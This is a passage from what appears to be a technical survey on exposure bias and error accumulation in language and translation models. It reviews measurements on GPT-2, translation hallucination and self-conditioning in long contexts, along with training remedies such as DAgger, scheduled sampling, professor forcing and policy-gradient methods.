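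A ratio near 1 doesn't mean that the text is good. A model that chose words by their overall frequency, regardless of the prefix, would have no exposure bias, as He and colleagues point out, but its output would be nonsense. Their tests also stopped at prefixes of about 100 tokens.

### Excess error in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues studied longer texts and came to the opposite conclusion. They gave the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it write up to a maximum length of 512 tokens. They then measured how far the model's regret exceeded the level it would have without error accumulation. With $R(l)$ for the regret over the first $l$ tokens and $\epsilon$ for the average error per step on human prefixes, the excess error is

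$$\%\text{ExAccErr}(l)=\frac{R(l)-l\epsilon}{l\epsilon}\times 100$$

A value of 0 means errors do not accumulate, and a value of 50 means the model's error is 50% higher than it would be on human-written prefixes.

| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (beam of 5) | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy search | 61% | 90% |
| Top-p sampling (0.94) | 49% | 22% |
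| Plain sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Top-k sampling (100) | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

Arora and colleagues show how each decoding method continues a passage about a naval blockade in the American Civil War. Greedy search produced one sentence about the blockade and then repeated it to the end. Sampling at temperature 1.2 avoided the repetition but produced a made-up "Battle of Camp Amish". That setting has the lowest excess error in the table, so low excess error does not guarantee accuracy.

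The per-step error $\epsilon$ is the same for every decoding method because it is measured only on human-written prefixes. Arora and colleagues therefore infer that the differences in the table come from accumulated errors rather than from the model. But greedy and beam search also make prefixes less like human text. Plain sampling doesn't add this effect, so its 39% is the best estimate here of the harm from the model's imperfections.

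Arora and colleagues describe the total error as growing near-quadratically, because the excess percentage rises almost linearly with length. The total error still stays close to the bottom of its possible range. An excess of 61% makes it 1.6 times the level without accumulation, whereas the upper bound for 500 tokens is 500 times that level.

They also tested whether perplexity reveals error accumulation. The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per step, but only 0.40 with the regret per token of generated text. The first figure mostly confirms their algebra, in which the two quantities differ by a constant. The second supports the view that testing on human prefixes misses error accumulation. However, both correlations are across text lengths for a single model, so they do not show whether a model with lower perplexity accumulates less error.

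The greatest difficulty in measuring regret is that it depends on the probabilities of what a person would write after each of GPT-2's prefixes, which nobody can supply. As a substitute, Arora and colleagues used a second GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on the same Wikipedia collection. This reference model also learned by teacher forcing, so if GPT-2 has repeated a sentence ten times, the reference may well assign a high probability to an eleventh repetition. The two models' predictions would then match where a reader would see an obvious failure, making the measured excess too low.

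Memorization could also lower the percentage. The prompts came from the training part of the collection, so the reference model may have partly memorized how the passages continue. Its predictions would then differ more from GPT-2's on human prefixes, which raises $\epsilon$ and lowers the percentage. But the reference model may also predict badly after the stranger prefixes that GPT-2 generates, and the measure would count those mistakes as GPT-2's, so the net effect is unclear. The ranking of the decoding methods is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, especially since it is consistent with the independent count of repetitions.

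Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, used the same measure on small models that answer questions about images, with a larger model of 7 to 8 billion parameters as the reference. The excess error rose quickly at first and then leveled off at about 30%. When the percentage is constant, the total error grows in proportion to length rather than to its square, as in the earlier example of a model with a 20% chance of getting back on track at each step.

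These results conflict less than they seem to. An EB-C of 1.02 is equivalent to an excess error of 2% at one step, compared with 39% for GPT-2 with plain sampling. But He and colleagues used distances with a maximum value, while the log-ratio loss of Arora and colleagues has no maximum, so a few prefixes on which the two models disagree strongly can dominate the average. Arora and colleagues also used texts several times longer, and they scored a general model with one specialized in Wikipedia, whereas He and colleagues tested a model on the kind of text it was trained on. Chen and colleagues tested their small models on examples like those in training and still found an excess error of 30%, which suggests that the loss and the length matter more than the difference between training and test text.

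### Hallucination in translation

Exposure bias can still do much more harm when the text is unfamiliar. Translation systems sometimes hallucinate, meaning they write a fluent sentence that has nothing to do with the source. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained a system on medical texts and tested it on software manuals, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. It translated the German for "We found him" as "Do not pass it". Human annotators found hallucinations in 33% to 35% of the translations from these unfamiliar domains, but in only 1% to 2% of medical ones.

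To find out how much of this came from exposure bias, Wang and Sennrich trained the systems further with minimum risk training, which samples several complete translations from the system and makes the better ones more probable, so the system learns from its own prefixes. The share of hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one system and from 33% to 26% in another. Translation quality did not improve on medical texts, which were familiar to the systems, so testing only on familiar text would have missed the harm from exposure bias.

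A second experiment shows how a hallucination continues once it has started. Wang and Sennrich gave the system an unfamiliar source sentence and measured the probability it assigned to each word of the correct translation and to each word of a random medical sentence of equal length. For the first few words, the system gave the correct translation clearly higher probabilities. After that, the probabilities for the two sentences were about the same, so the later words do little to lower the wrong sentence's score relative to the correct one.

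Part of this could be label bias, which comes from the model's design. But minimum risk training widened the gap between correct and random sentences without changing that design, so the system had also learned to rely too much on the preceding words and too little on the source. On medical texts, the first words of the correct translation were so much more probable than the alternatives that the system seldom started a wrong sentence.

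The same mechanism explains why a wider beam can make translations worse. A larger beam keeps more unlikely openings, and a hallucination that isn't pruned in the first few words can end up with the highest total score. With the better of the two teacher-forced systems, the hallucination rate rose from 27% with greedy search to 39% with a beam of 50. With minimum risk training, it rose from 24% to 32%.

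The experiment suggests that exposure bias causes about a fifth of the hallucinations, but this estimate is rough. Minimum risk training changes the training objective as well as the prefixes, so the new objective may account for some of the improvement. The training may also remove only part of the exposure bias. Most of the hallucinations remained, and the unfamiliar vocabulary of the new texts probably caused many of them.

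### Mistakes in a model's context

GPT-2 and these translation systems are small by current standards. Researchers working on larger models have moved from studying single tokens to studying whole answers, and they treat the model's earlier answers in a conversation as the prefix for the next one.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) introduces a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

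Sinha and colleagues found that the accuracy of individual turns also fell, although they counted a turn as correct whenever the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was wrong. A constant error rate would make a perfect run less likely as the number of turns grows, but it would not explain this drop.

Accuracy might have fallen because the growing context was hard to process whatever it contained, or because the model's earlier mistakes led to new ones. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by replacing the model's earlier answers with invented ones that had a chosen error rate, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. Any loss that remained when all the earlier answers were correct came from the context's length, and any further loss as they added errors came from those errors.

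Both causes were real, and scale affected them differently. With an error-free history, larger models did better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100. Errors in the history made the large models worse too, and more errors did more harm. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They also found it in more realistic tests where models act in simulated households or online shops.

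Self-conditioning is a form of error accumulation, but it may not be exposure bias. Sinha and colleagues connect it with in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. If the examples contain mistakes, the most likely continuation contains mistakes too. A perfect model of human text would show the same tendency, because a person who has already made ten mistakes in a column of sums will probably make an eleventh. Matching human text more closely would therefore not remove this kind of error, which may be why scaling up models does not remove it.

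Thinking models, which write a long chain of thought before each answer and are usually trained with rewards for correct results, mostly avoided this problem. In thinking mode, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards may make a model less likely to continue a pattern, or that the model may treat each turn separately because the software deletes its earlier chains of thought. In the chains of thought they read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing old turns also helped models without a thinking mode, but asking those models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

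Thinking gives less protection when the earlier mistake concerns the same question. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked a model a question, inserted a wrong answer as if the model had given it, and asked again. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, allowing Gemini up to 2,048 tokens of thinking. On geometry problems, the inserted answers lowered accuracy by 37% on average, and all three models did worse. On programming problems, five wrong answers lowered it by 36%. Each model had failed these problems at its first attempt, so the effect might be different on easier ones.

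In three small open models, a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 10% to 42% when it appeared once and by 24% to 62% when it appeared five times. The models were largely copying the inserted answer. On graduate-level science questions with four options, Nam and colleagues inserted a randomly chosen wrong option ten times, then counted how often a model that answered wrongly chose that option. A model choosing blindly among the three wrong options would pick it a third of the time, but the seven models tested picked it in 75% to 99% of cases. Repeating a correct answer also made the models settle on fewer options, so the copying did not depend on the answer being wrong.

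A wrong solution in the context can hurt a model's performance even when the model recognizes that it is wrong. *Contextual Drag* (2026) describes tests on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The models received a wrong draft solution, and the analysis kept only the cases where they correctly judged it wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did far worse than without a draft. Nemotron models partly recovered, and in some cases did better than without a draft.

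In these experiments, researchers wrote or selected the wrong answers, and a history in which every answer is wrong is rare in practice. The results show how strongly models react to errors in the context, but the harm in ordinary use also depends on how often models make such errors.

### Bad prefixes or long contexts

In a normal run, a long context also tends to contain many errors. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated length from errors in a task of 400 simple steps. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to write a running count of the records, copy the code, add the numbers, and report any code that had appeared before. The model's answers, including its mistakes, stayed in its context.

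The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one of the model's earlier counts by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. This single error made every later count wrong, as in the worst case of the regret bounds, even though the model still added one correctly at each step. A reminder of the true count before every message brought all 20 runs back to the correct count within two steps.

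The model failed differently at recognizing repeated codes. Its error rate rose from 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. To test whether earlier mistakes caused this rise, Serval looked only at steps before the first error of any kind, when the history was still correct. The rate still rose, from 0.1% to 1.3%. The second figure is based on only five errors, but repeating the experiment on another machine gave almost the same result. The rate rose partly because a code from 150 or 300 steps back is harder to recognize than a recent one, and such distant repeats can occur only late in a run. False alarms, in which the model mistook a new code for an old one, also became much more common.

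Context can also cause errors when nothing in it is wrong. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each message, the count failed in all 20 runs, although it had never failed without the block. Falling accuracy over a long run is not enough to identify which of these causes is responsible, and each needs a different remedy. If the model carries a wrong value forward, it needs a reminder of the correct one. If errors lead to more errors, the remedy is a cleaner history or different training. If the errors come from length, the remedy is a model that handles long contexts better.

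### Recovery and very long tasks

Performance on long tasks puts an upper bound on the combined harm from these causes. Sinha and colleagues gave models lists of words that stood for numbers and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. The leading thinking models of 2025 managed many more. By LeCun's formula, a model that completes $H$ steps with probability 0.8 has an error rate of $1-0.8^{1/H}$ per step.

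| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

Each step can take several tokens, so the error rate per token is even lower. The 1% error rate per token often used to illustrate LeCun's argument is therefore far too high for these models, at least on easy steps. The result does not show whether the models made almost no mistakes or made some and corrected them, because the test scored only the final total. A sum is also a relatively easy test, because a model can add the numbers in any order and in separate groups.

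Small improvements in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of tasks a model can complete. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the number of steps a model can complete with a given probability. Sinha and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks leading models complete half the time was doubling about every seven months. If models never repaired their errors, the error rate per step would have to halve about every seven months to keep up that pace. Better recovery from errors would also let models complete longer tasks, even if they made errors just as often.

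Agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line, recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied pairs of errors within a run and found that agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors without help. They recovered from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as one they had already recovered from, and from 47.5% when it was of a different type. Earlier mistakes therefore seem to help if the context also shows how the agent fixed them, unlike the uncorrected mistakes in the self-conditioning experiments. But the comparison was not controlled, and some types of error may be easier to fix whenever they occur.

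An agent's mistake can also have effects outside its context. If an agent deletes the wrong file, removing that step from its context does not restore the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments on self-conditioning had no external environment, so a bad record and a bad situation always occurred together. When the effects of a mistake remain, cleaning the history does harm because the agent loses the information that something needs repair.

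## Training on prefixes the model has written itself

A direct way to reduce exposure bias is to include the model's own output in its training prefixes and train it to predict the correct next token. But the correct token is hard to determine when no person wrote the prefix.

### Asking an expert

A cloned driving policy does badly near the ditch because the expert never drove there. Ross and colleagues address this with DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which lets the policy drive and then asks the expert what it should have done:

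1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recording.
2. The current policy performs the task, and the software records the states it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those states.
4. A new policy learns from all the examples collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

The final step is to keep the policy that does best in validation. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to the task length $T$, at least one policy has an error rate on its own states that exceeds the best achievable rate on the collected states by only a small multiple of $1/T$. Over the whole task, this excess adds up to a constant. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single minimum, and neural networks do not meet that condition.

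Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were nearly alike and contained no recoveries. With one lap per round, DAgger had produced a policy that never fell off after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get free. The player trained with DAgger also got stuck, but it received the expert's advice there and learned to escape.

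Their third test was reading handwritten words one letter at a time, with the previous guess as an extra input. Accuracy was 82% without the previous letter, 83.6% with teacher forcing and 85.5% with DAgger. DAgger needs no additional expert labels in this task, because the right answer for an image of an "n" is "n" whatever the model guessed for the letter before.

In text generation, there is no such image to determine the correct next word. A corpus contains continuations only for prefixes that somebody wrote, and a model's own 20-word prefix is almost certainly not among them. A human annotator could supply the next word, but DAgger would need a label for every token of every rollout, and new labels in each round. A stronger language model can replace the annotator, as in on-policy distillation.

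### Scheduled sampling

Bengio and colleagues manage without an expert by taking every target from the training sentence, even when the prefix has changed. Their method, scheduled sampling, processes a sentence from left to right. At each position:

1. With probability $\epsilon_i$, the network receives the true previous token. Otherwise it receives a token of its own, either sampled or the most probable one.
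2. The network predicts the next token.
3. The loss is the usual one, with the token at that position in the training sentence as the target.

Here $i$ counts the batches of training examples so far. With $\epsilon_i=1$ this is teacher forcing, and with $\epsilon_i=0$ the network receives only its own output. An untrained network produces almost random words, so Bengio and colleagues start with a high $\epsilon_i$ and lower it by one of three schedules:

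$$\text{linear: } \epsilon_i=\max(\epsilon_{\min},\,k-ci)$$

$$\text{exponential: } \epsilon_i=k^i \quad (k<1)$$

$$\text{inverse sigmoid: } \epsilon_i=\frac{k}{k+e^{i/k}} \quad (k\ge 1)$$

The constant $k$ plays a different role in each schedule. The values below use invented constants: $k=1$, $c=0.0001$ and $\epsilon_{\min}=0$ for the linear one, $k=0.9998$ for the exponential and $k=1{,}000$ for the inverse sigmoid.

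| Batch | 0 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Inverse sigmoid | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The exponential schedule introduces the network's own words from the start of training, while the inverse sigmoid delays them until the network has learned something. Bengio and colleagues used the inverse sigmoid for image captioning and parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure), and linear schedules for speech recognition.

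| Task and measure | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | Own output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (BLEU, higher is better) | 28.8 | 30.6 | 11.2 |
| Parsing (F1, higher is better) | 86.5 | 88.1 | Often not valid trees |
| Speech (error rate, lower is better) | 46.0% | 34.5% | 35.8% |

The captioning system also won a 2015 competition on MSCOCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. In the speech experiment, the teacher-forced network had an error rate of 15.0% when it received the true previous label and 46.0% when it had to use its own. Each label covers a short slice of sound, and neighboring slices often have the same label. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to rely on the previous labels and made too little use of the sound. Training on its own unreliable labels forced it to use the sound. As with handwriting, the correct label stays the same after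 a wrong guess, so scheduled sampling never trained the network on a wrong target.

The poor captions in the last column show that a model also needs correct prefixes while it learns. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, analyze this need in a one-layer transformer that must multiply an unknown selection of ones and minus ones, two numbers at a time. They show that one training update is enough if the prefix contains the correct intermediate products. Without those products, the model can still learn quickly if a built-in check blanks out steps that rely on uninformative earlier results.

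### When the old target is wrong

Suppose the training sentence is "The cat sat down", and the model samples "black" after "The". The target for the third word is still "sat", so scheduled sampling raises the probability of "sat" after "The black". A person would have continued with "cat" or another noun. The model learns to predict the next word of the training sentence even when it doesn't fit the words the model has sampled.

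Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that more data does not cure this. His proof uses sequences of two words. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the true distributions of the first and second words, $P_{2\mid z}$ the true distribution of second words after the first word $z$, and $Q$ the model's versions of these. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling minimizes

$$\begin{aligned}D={}&\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,Q_1)\\&+\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{2\mid z}\,\|\,Q_{2\mid z})\big]\\&+(1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_2\,\|\,Q_{2\mid z})\big]\end{aligned}$$

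The line with $\epsilon$ covers the cases where the true first word is kept, and it pulls the model toward the right continuation of that word. The line with $1-\epsilon$ covers the cases where the model's own word replaces it. The target still comes from the original sentence, whose first word the model never received, so this line pulls every prediction toward $P_2$, the distribution of second words across the whole corpus.

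Take a corpus in which half the sentences are "Cats purr" and half are "Dogs bark", and a model that already gives each first word a probability of one half. When the prefix is "Dogs" because the training sentence begins that way, the target is always "bark". When the model has sampled "Dogs" itself, the training sentence is equally likely to be either one, so the target is "purr" half the time. The model that minimizes the loss therefore gives "purr" after "Dogs" a probability of

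$$\frac{1-\epsilon}{2}$$

With $\epsilon=0.5$, a quarter of the sentences the model writes are "Dogs purr" or "Cats bark". With $\epsilon=0$, half are, because the second word no longer depends on the first. A model trained with teacher forcing would write none. Statisticians call a training method inconsistent if it fails to recover the true distribution even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model.

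Huszár concludes that scheduled sampling pushes a network toward learning which words are common at each position and ignoring the words before them. At the extreme, its internal state would only track the current position. Its earlier mistakes would then not affect its later predictions, but only because it would no longer use the prefix.

Huszár guesses that the method won the competition because training stopped before the network reached the minimum of the flawed objective, and the network happened to pass through a better model on the way. The photographs probably helped as well. If a picture shows a dog, the captions in the corpus and the words the model substitutes are mostly about dogs, so fewer targets clash with their prefixes.

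Huszár also argues that teacher-forced models write odd sentences because of their training objective, not their training prefixes, so changing the prefixes leaves the cause in place. Maximum likelihood minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, which penalizes a model heavily for missing something people write but only lightly for writing things they never would. If the aim is natural-looking text, he considers the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, the ideal measure.

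### Replies and repairs

In *Professor Forcing*, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) accept that scheduled sampling may not converge to the correct model. But they say it made generated sequences more robust, which suggests that teacher forcing has a real fault. They also note that the damage is smaller when the model writes only short stretches itself, because the original target is then more likely to fit.

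Schmidt offers another explanation for the gains: altering the prefixes acts as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. If this were the whole explanation, random words in the prefixes should help as much as the model's own words.

Bengio and colleagues ran this test on their captioning system by drawing the replacement words uniformly from the vocabulary. BLEU rose from 28.8 to 29.2 with random words and to 30.6 with scheduled sampling. CIDEr, another measure of overlap with human captions, rose from 89.5 to 90.9 and 92.1, respectively. Random words therefore achieved about a fifth of the improvement on BLEU and about half on CIDEr. The rest seems to require training on the model's own mistakes, although each score comes from one small captioning system. On parsing, with only 40,000 training sentences, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether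 the gain came from less overfitting or from a smaller mismatch between training and decoding.

Random corruption keeps training parallel, because the software can prepare the altered prefixes in advance without running the model. It also seldom pairs a plausible prefix with a wrong target, since most words drawn from a vocabulary of 8,857 would make no sense in that position. But for the same reason, it gives the model little practice with the errors it is likely to make.

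Other researchers kept using the model's own words but changed the schedule. *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) chooses replacements based on the model's confidence, and *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) chooses them based on position in the sentence.

In *Flipped Classroom*, Teutsch and Mäder (2022) reversed the schedule, starting training with the network's own outputs and ending with true inputs. They trained recurrent networks to forecast simulated chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow quickly, and compared each schedule with the better of two baselines, pure teacher forcing and training only on the network's own outputs. Scheduled sampling reduced forecast error by 46% and 15% on two systems but increased it by 11% and 22% on two others. The best reversed schedule reduced the error on all four,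 by 18% to 76%.

This result agrees with Huszár's analysis, because a reversed schedule ends on the objective that the true distribution minimizes. But it may not carry over to text, because an untrained language model outputs unrelated words rather than the somewhat wrong numbers that an untrained forecaster produces.

### Two passes for transformers

Bengio and colleagues found that scheduled sampling was no slower than teacher forcing for recurrent networks. A transformer, however, cannot train on all positions in parallel when its inputs depend on its own earlier outputs.

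*Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues, 2019) measured how much scheduled sampling slows the training of a small transformer that writes dialogue replies. Training ran at 47 steps per second with teacher forcing and 0.13 with ordinary scheduled sampling, which is about 360 times slower.

*Scheduled Sampling for Transformers* (Mihaylova and Martins, 2019) avoids most of this extra training time by running the decoder twice with the same parameters. In the first pass, the decoder receives the training sentence and predicts the word at every position at once. For "The cat sat down", it might predict "The dog was on". The software then mixes the two sequences at random, which could give "The dog was down". In the second pass, the decoder receives this mixture, and the loss compares its predictions with the original sentence, so the target after "The dog" is "sat".

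The mixture is not a true rollout, because the model predicted "was" to follow "The cat", but in the mixture it follows "The dog". Huszár's objection also applies to the two-pass method, since the targets still come from the original sentence.

Mihaylova and Martins tested several ways of feeding the first-pass predictions into the second pass. Some use a single word's vector, while others blend several words' vectors according to their scores. The table gives BLEU on two translation tasks.

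| Replacement in the second pass | German–English | Japanese–English |
|---|---|---|
| None (teacher forcing) | 29.6 | 19.5 |
| Most probable word | 20.6 | 15.1 |
| Blend of the top five words | 29.4 | 20.2 |
| Blend of all words, with random noise | 29.6 | 20.9 |
| The same blend, with corrections to both passes | 10.6 | 17.1 |

Using single words hurt performance badly, and the best blend helped in only one of the two language pairs. Blends may do better because they usually give some weight to the correct word, so the original target still fits. The last row follows an idea by Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2017), who let the training signal flow back through the model's choice of replacement so that the model can learn which early choices led to later errors. With this method, performance began to fall early in training. Mihaylova and Martins suspect that the model first needed a longer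 period of pure teacher forcing.

Duckworth and colleagues brought the mixture closer to a real rollout by repeating the first pass, each time using the previous mixture as input. If every token comes from the model, each pass finalizes one more position. They proved that after as many passes as there are tokens, the prefix has the same distribution as the model's own samples.

The extra passes made little difference. On the dialogue task, mean BLEU was 14.1 with teacher forcing, 14.6 with one round of replacement and 14.6 with ten, while training slowed from 35 steps per second to 10. The best setting averaged 14.7, a gain of 0.6 points over teacher forcing, although the paper's abstract gives 1.6. On translation, the method scored 28.6 against 28.7 for teacher forcing.

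Results on summarization depended on the model and the decoding method. In the table, ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary.

| Model and decoding method | Teacher forcing | Parallel scheduled sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters, greedy search | 28.7 | 31.2 |
| 60 million parameters, beam search | 34.4 | 34.8 |
| 210 million parameters, greedy search | 37.9 | 38.4 |
| 210 million parameters, beam search | 39.8 | 39.1 |

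The method helped most with the smaller model using greedy search, and it made the larger model using beam search slightly worse. A stronger model with a better search may make fewer mistakes to learn from. The larger model also worked with longer texts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

### Matching internal states

Lamb and colleagues' professor forcing avoids wrong targets by training the network to predict words only from true prefixes, as in teacher forcing. The network also generates sequences freely, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell from the first network's internal states whether the prefix is true text or generated. The first network is then additionally trained to make these states indistinguishable to the discriminator. If this succeeds, its behavior during generation should resemble its behavior in training.

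The benefits of professor forcing appeared mainly in long sequences. Lamb and colleagues trained a network on handwriting samples of 50 pen movements and had it generate 1,000. Volunteers preferred the professor-forced handwriting to the teacher-forced version in 77% of 768 comparisons. Listeners also rated professor-forced synthetic chanting higher, at 2.2 against 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 3. On English text, professor forcing reduced the loss only slightly when predicting letter by letter, from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, and made no difference when predicting whole words. Training took three times as long in the letter experiment. The method also has to generate sequences throughout training, which would be especially slow for a transformer.

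### Explaining a predicted label

*Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) applies scheduled sampling to a single label instead of to every word. It trains models to read a nurse's notes from a telephone health line in Alberta, choose one of 12 recommendations, such as home care or an immediate visit to the emergency department, and then explain the choice. Training usually provides the correct recommendation in the prompt for the explanation, but in use the model has to explain its own recommendation, which may be wrong.

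The model first learns to write explanations from the notes alone. It then learns to predict labels and write explanations together. For the first 5% of this second stage, every explanation follows the correct label. The share that follows the model's predicted label then rises steadily, reaches 90% after about three-fifths of the stage, and stays there. Within the explanation, training still uses teacher forcing.

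With a model of 250 million parameters, Reason2Decide scored an F1 of 59.9, averaged over the 12 recommendations, against 57.1 for a model trained only to predict labels. A separate language model rated how well the explanations justified the recommendations, giving Reason2Decide 4.37 out of 5 and two versions of an earlier method 4.05 and 4.09.

Hasan and colleagues also trained a version without scheduled sampling. Its F1 on the nurses' notes fell to 57.3, but its explanations overlapped with the reference explanations by almost the same amount. On a small set of 82 yes-or-no biomedical questions, scheduled sampling did not change F1, but the explanations matched the references somewhat better with it.

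The higher F1 on the notes must have come through the parameters that the two tasks share. The model chooses its recommendation from the notes alone, before it writes the explanation, so predicted labels cannot affect that choice at test time. This fits Schmidt's view that such methods act as regularization.

Huszár's problem also arises with the label. Scheduled sampling changes the prompt only when the predicted label is wrong, and the target is then still the explanation written for the correct label. If the model recommends home care for a baby who is gasping for air, training teaches it to follow that recommendation with reasons for going to the emergency department. A nurse might notice the contradiction and catch the error, but the model has not learned to justify its own decision.

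## Training on whole generated sequences: rewards and on-policy distillation

Because scheduled sampling can train a model on targets that don't fit what it has written, Ranzato and colleagues proposed letting the model generate a whole sequence and then training it based on how good that sequence is. The score may be a single reward for the whole sequence or, if a stronger model provides it, a separate score for each token. Both methods are on-policy, meaning that the model trains on sequences it generated itself.

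### The policy gradient

A reward such as BLEU has no useful derivative, because a tiny change in a model's parameters usually changes none of the words it writes. The average reward does have one, because it also depends on how probable each text is. For an input $x$, such as a sentence to translate, let $y$ be a rollout and $r(y)$ its reward. The average is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y}p_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(y)$$

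The derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$, so $\nabla p_\theta=p_\theta\nabla\log p_\theta$. Substituting this and splitting the logarithm by the chain rule of probability gives the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[r(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})\right]$$

The sum is the ordinary teacher-forcing update, computed on the model's own text instead of human text and scaled by the reward. Because the model generates every prefix, the training prefixes follow the same distribution as the prefixes at inference.

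The expectation covers all possible texts, so in practice training uses a noisy estimate from a few samples. Suppose a model gives two translations a probability of one half each, and their BLEU rewards are 0.6 and 0.5. The derivative of the average reward with respect to the better translation's logit is 0.025. A single sample gives an estimate of 0.30 if the model generates the better translation and −0.25 if it generates the worse one. Both rewards are positive, so each update raises the probability of whichever translation was sampled. The estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is 11 times its mean.

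Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from the reward makes the estimate less noisy. It leaves the average unchanged because the probabilities of all texts always add up to one, so the terms containing $b$ cancel. With $b=0.55$, both samples in the example give exactly 0.025. Estimates from real texts still vary, because a single reward applies to hundreds of word choices.

### MIXER and minimum risk training

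Ranzato and colleagues estimated the gradient from one rollout at a time. A network with random parameters would learn nothing this way, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ ten-word sentences and the network would almost never generate one that earned a reward. Their method, MIXER, therefore starts from a network trained by teacher forcing. It then mixes the teacher-forcing loss with the reward, and the network gradually moves away from its starting point as it uses more of its own words. The reward is the same metric used at test time, either BLEU or ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs of a reference text that reappear in the output.

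On summarization, translation and image captioning, MIXER with greedy search beat both teacher forcing and scheduled sampling. It also beat teacher forcing with beam search, even though beam search typically adds one or two BLEU points, and it generated text at least ten times as fast as a beam of ten. Some of the improvement in scores may come from training directly on the test metric, which would help even a model with no exposure bias. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists successors that changed the source of the learning signal, including SeqGAN, which combines the policy gradient with adversarial training.

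Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, compare many translations of the same sentence instead of relying on one. The software samples up to 100 from the model, removes duplicates and adds the human translation. Within this set $S$, it rescales the model's probabilities and minimizes the expected loss, or risk:

$$R=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\Delta(y),\qquad Q(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}p_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

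Here $\Delta(y)$ is the loss of a translation, by default its negative BLEU score. Shen and colleagues illustrate the risk with three candidates and four possible models:

| | Loss | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Middle candidate | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Worst candidate | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
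| Risk | | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.83 |

The risk falls as probability moves toward the best candidate. Differentiating it shows that the method has a built-in baseline:

$$\nabla R=\alpha\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\big(\Delta(y)-R\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

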